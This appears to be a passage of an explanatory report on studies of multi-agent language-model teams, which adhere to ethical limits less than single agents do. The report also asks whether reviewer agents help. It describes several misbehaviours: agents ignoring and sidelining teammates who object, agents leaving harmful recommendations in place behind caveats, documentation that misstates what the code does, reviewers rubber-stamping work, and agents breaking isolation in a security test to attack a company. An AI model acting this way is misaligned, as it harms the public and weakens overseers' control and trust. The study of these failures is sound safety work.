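Crowd workers then rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. They were told to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The model graders had given the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap in the same direction. Only one person rated each proposal, so agreement between raters couldn't be measured.

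The experiment shows that dividing work among agents can change the outcome. Every member of a team was the same model, so the experiment does not show what happens when components have been trained on different objectives. SysDPO and Optimas do involve separately trained components, but their tests measured task success, not harm to customers or the public. None of these studies both connected components with different training objectives and measured the effect on people outside the system.

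### How a team loses sight of a rule

The transcripts suggest several causes. A manager that splits a task may pass on the business goal but not the ethical limits. Agents with broad roles often raised concerns about a proposal. Those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering these concerns, whereas an agent working alone had to consider the whole request.

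When an agent refused to take part or raised an ethical concern, its teammates often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. Some agents that recognised a problem added a caveat or a plan for legal compliance but left the harmful recommendation in place. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to training that makes models helpful, since an agent may accommodate a teammate's request as it would a user's.

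Working around objections can make a team of models refuse far less often. Suppose a model refuses the bank's request 60% of the time. If five copies decide independently and the work goes ahead when at least one agrees, the team refuses only 0.6⁵ of the time, or about 8%. If a single objection stops the work, the team refuses about 99% of the time. Real copies don't decide independently, so the true figures would be less extreme, but the rule for handling disagreement would still matter.

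Some failures were ordinary coordination mistakes. In the news task, agents had to recommend 50 articles with as many views as possible and less than 5% misinformation. The researchers had made misinformation more popular than accurate news. In one run, one member of a team wrote documentation saying the program would minimise misinformation, but another wrote a program that gave misleading articles a higher priority. Neither noticed the contradiction, and misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent.

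These explanations come from reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the gap itself. The researchers could test them by repeating the ethical limits in every subtask, or by requiring the writer to answer each objection, and measuring whether the gap shrank. They did compare 90 teams of 3 to 16 agents with different hierarchies and contact lists, and found that scores did not depend strongly on structure. Adherence fell more clearly when they replaced some members with copies told to ignore ethics.

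Copies of a model can also coordinate in ways their developer did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a security test exchanged messages and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### Results for different models

The gap was not universal among the five models tested.

| Model | Teams compared with single agents |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Better on business goals, much lower adherence |
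| Claude Sonnet 4 | Large gap in adherence, clearest when instructions said to ignore ethics |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Little gap in most tasks, but a lasting one in news recommendation |
| GPT-4.1 | Similarly low adherence for both; single agents at least as effective |
| GPT-5-mini | Often less effective, because agents failed to send or format emails correctly |

The change from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 is the best evidence on whether training a model better also makes a team of its copies safer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap in adherence between single agents and teams fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the business tasks, and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the hospital task. Single agents scored about the same with both models, so the improvement was mainly in the teams. In the news task, both single agents and teams recommended less misinformation with the newer model, but the gap between them stayed at 0.14.

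Better training of the model therefore carried over to the team in only some tasks. We can't tell which part of the training was responsible, because the two models differ in many ways. Anthropic reported testing Opus 4.5 specifically for safety when it acts as an agent, which may have helped.

The results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini are harder to interpret, since OpenAI did not train its models on Anthropic's constitution. Shen and colleagues also graded them by principles drawn from OpenAI's Model Spec and found gaps in only some tasks, the largest being 1.4 points for the bank's request. It is unclear whether OpenAI trained these two models to follow the Model Spec. All five models date from 2025, and the gaps may be larger or smaller in later ones.

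### Do reviewers and critics help?

A natural response to these failures is to add another model to check the work. Suppose half of a writer's drafts are faulty, and a reviewer approves every good draft but misses a fifth of the faulty ones. Faulty drafts then make up 10 of every 60 approved, or 17%. A second reviewer with the same error rate reduces this to 2 in 52, or 4%, if its mistakes are independent of the first's, but the figure stays at 17% if it misses the same faults.

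Copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same errors, so a reviewer that can see different information, such as the insurance policy itself, is more useful than another copy.

Some experiments have found that critics improve answers. Du, Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that copies of a language model answered factual and mathematical questions more accurately after reading one another's answers and revising their own. Saunders and colleagues' critic helped people find many more planted flaws in summaries. In both cases the critic had a clear task, and whoever received the criticism was expected to use it.

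The benefit of checking is less certain in the coding system that Wu and colleagues tested. A single model solved 35.5% of the problems, and the system that also checked its code solved 36.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. After Optimas tuned the components to work together, the system solved 38.9%. A checking step may therefore help little until a developer adjusts the rest of the system to use it.

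In the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, coding agents needed a colleague's approval for their work. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own part of the program. In one case, an agent designed a strategy that would maximise misinformation, and its reviewer approved it despite having written a more balanced method itself. The researchers suggest that having a reviewer may even make the other agents less careful, because each can leave the ethical question to someone else. They also say that simple remedies based on review did not close the gap between teams and single agents, but they give no figures for this and leave monitoring agents to future work.

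These results conflict less than they seem to, because finding a factual error in a finished answer is easier than noticing that a group of models has dropped one of its original limits. To notice a dropped limit, a reviewer needs access to the original request and the final product, and the power to stop the work. It also needs instructions that name the goals the other models may have lost, including those of people outside the organisation.

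Before relying on a reviewer, the insurer could test it by planting false promises in some drafts and counting how many reach policyholders with and without the review. It would also have to count the good messages the reviewer blocks, because the filter in the earlier example would do well on a test that counted only false promises, even though it removed the most useful of the three messages.
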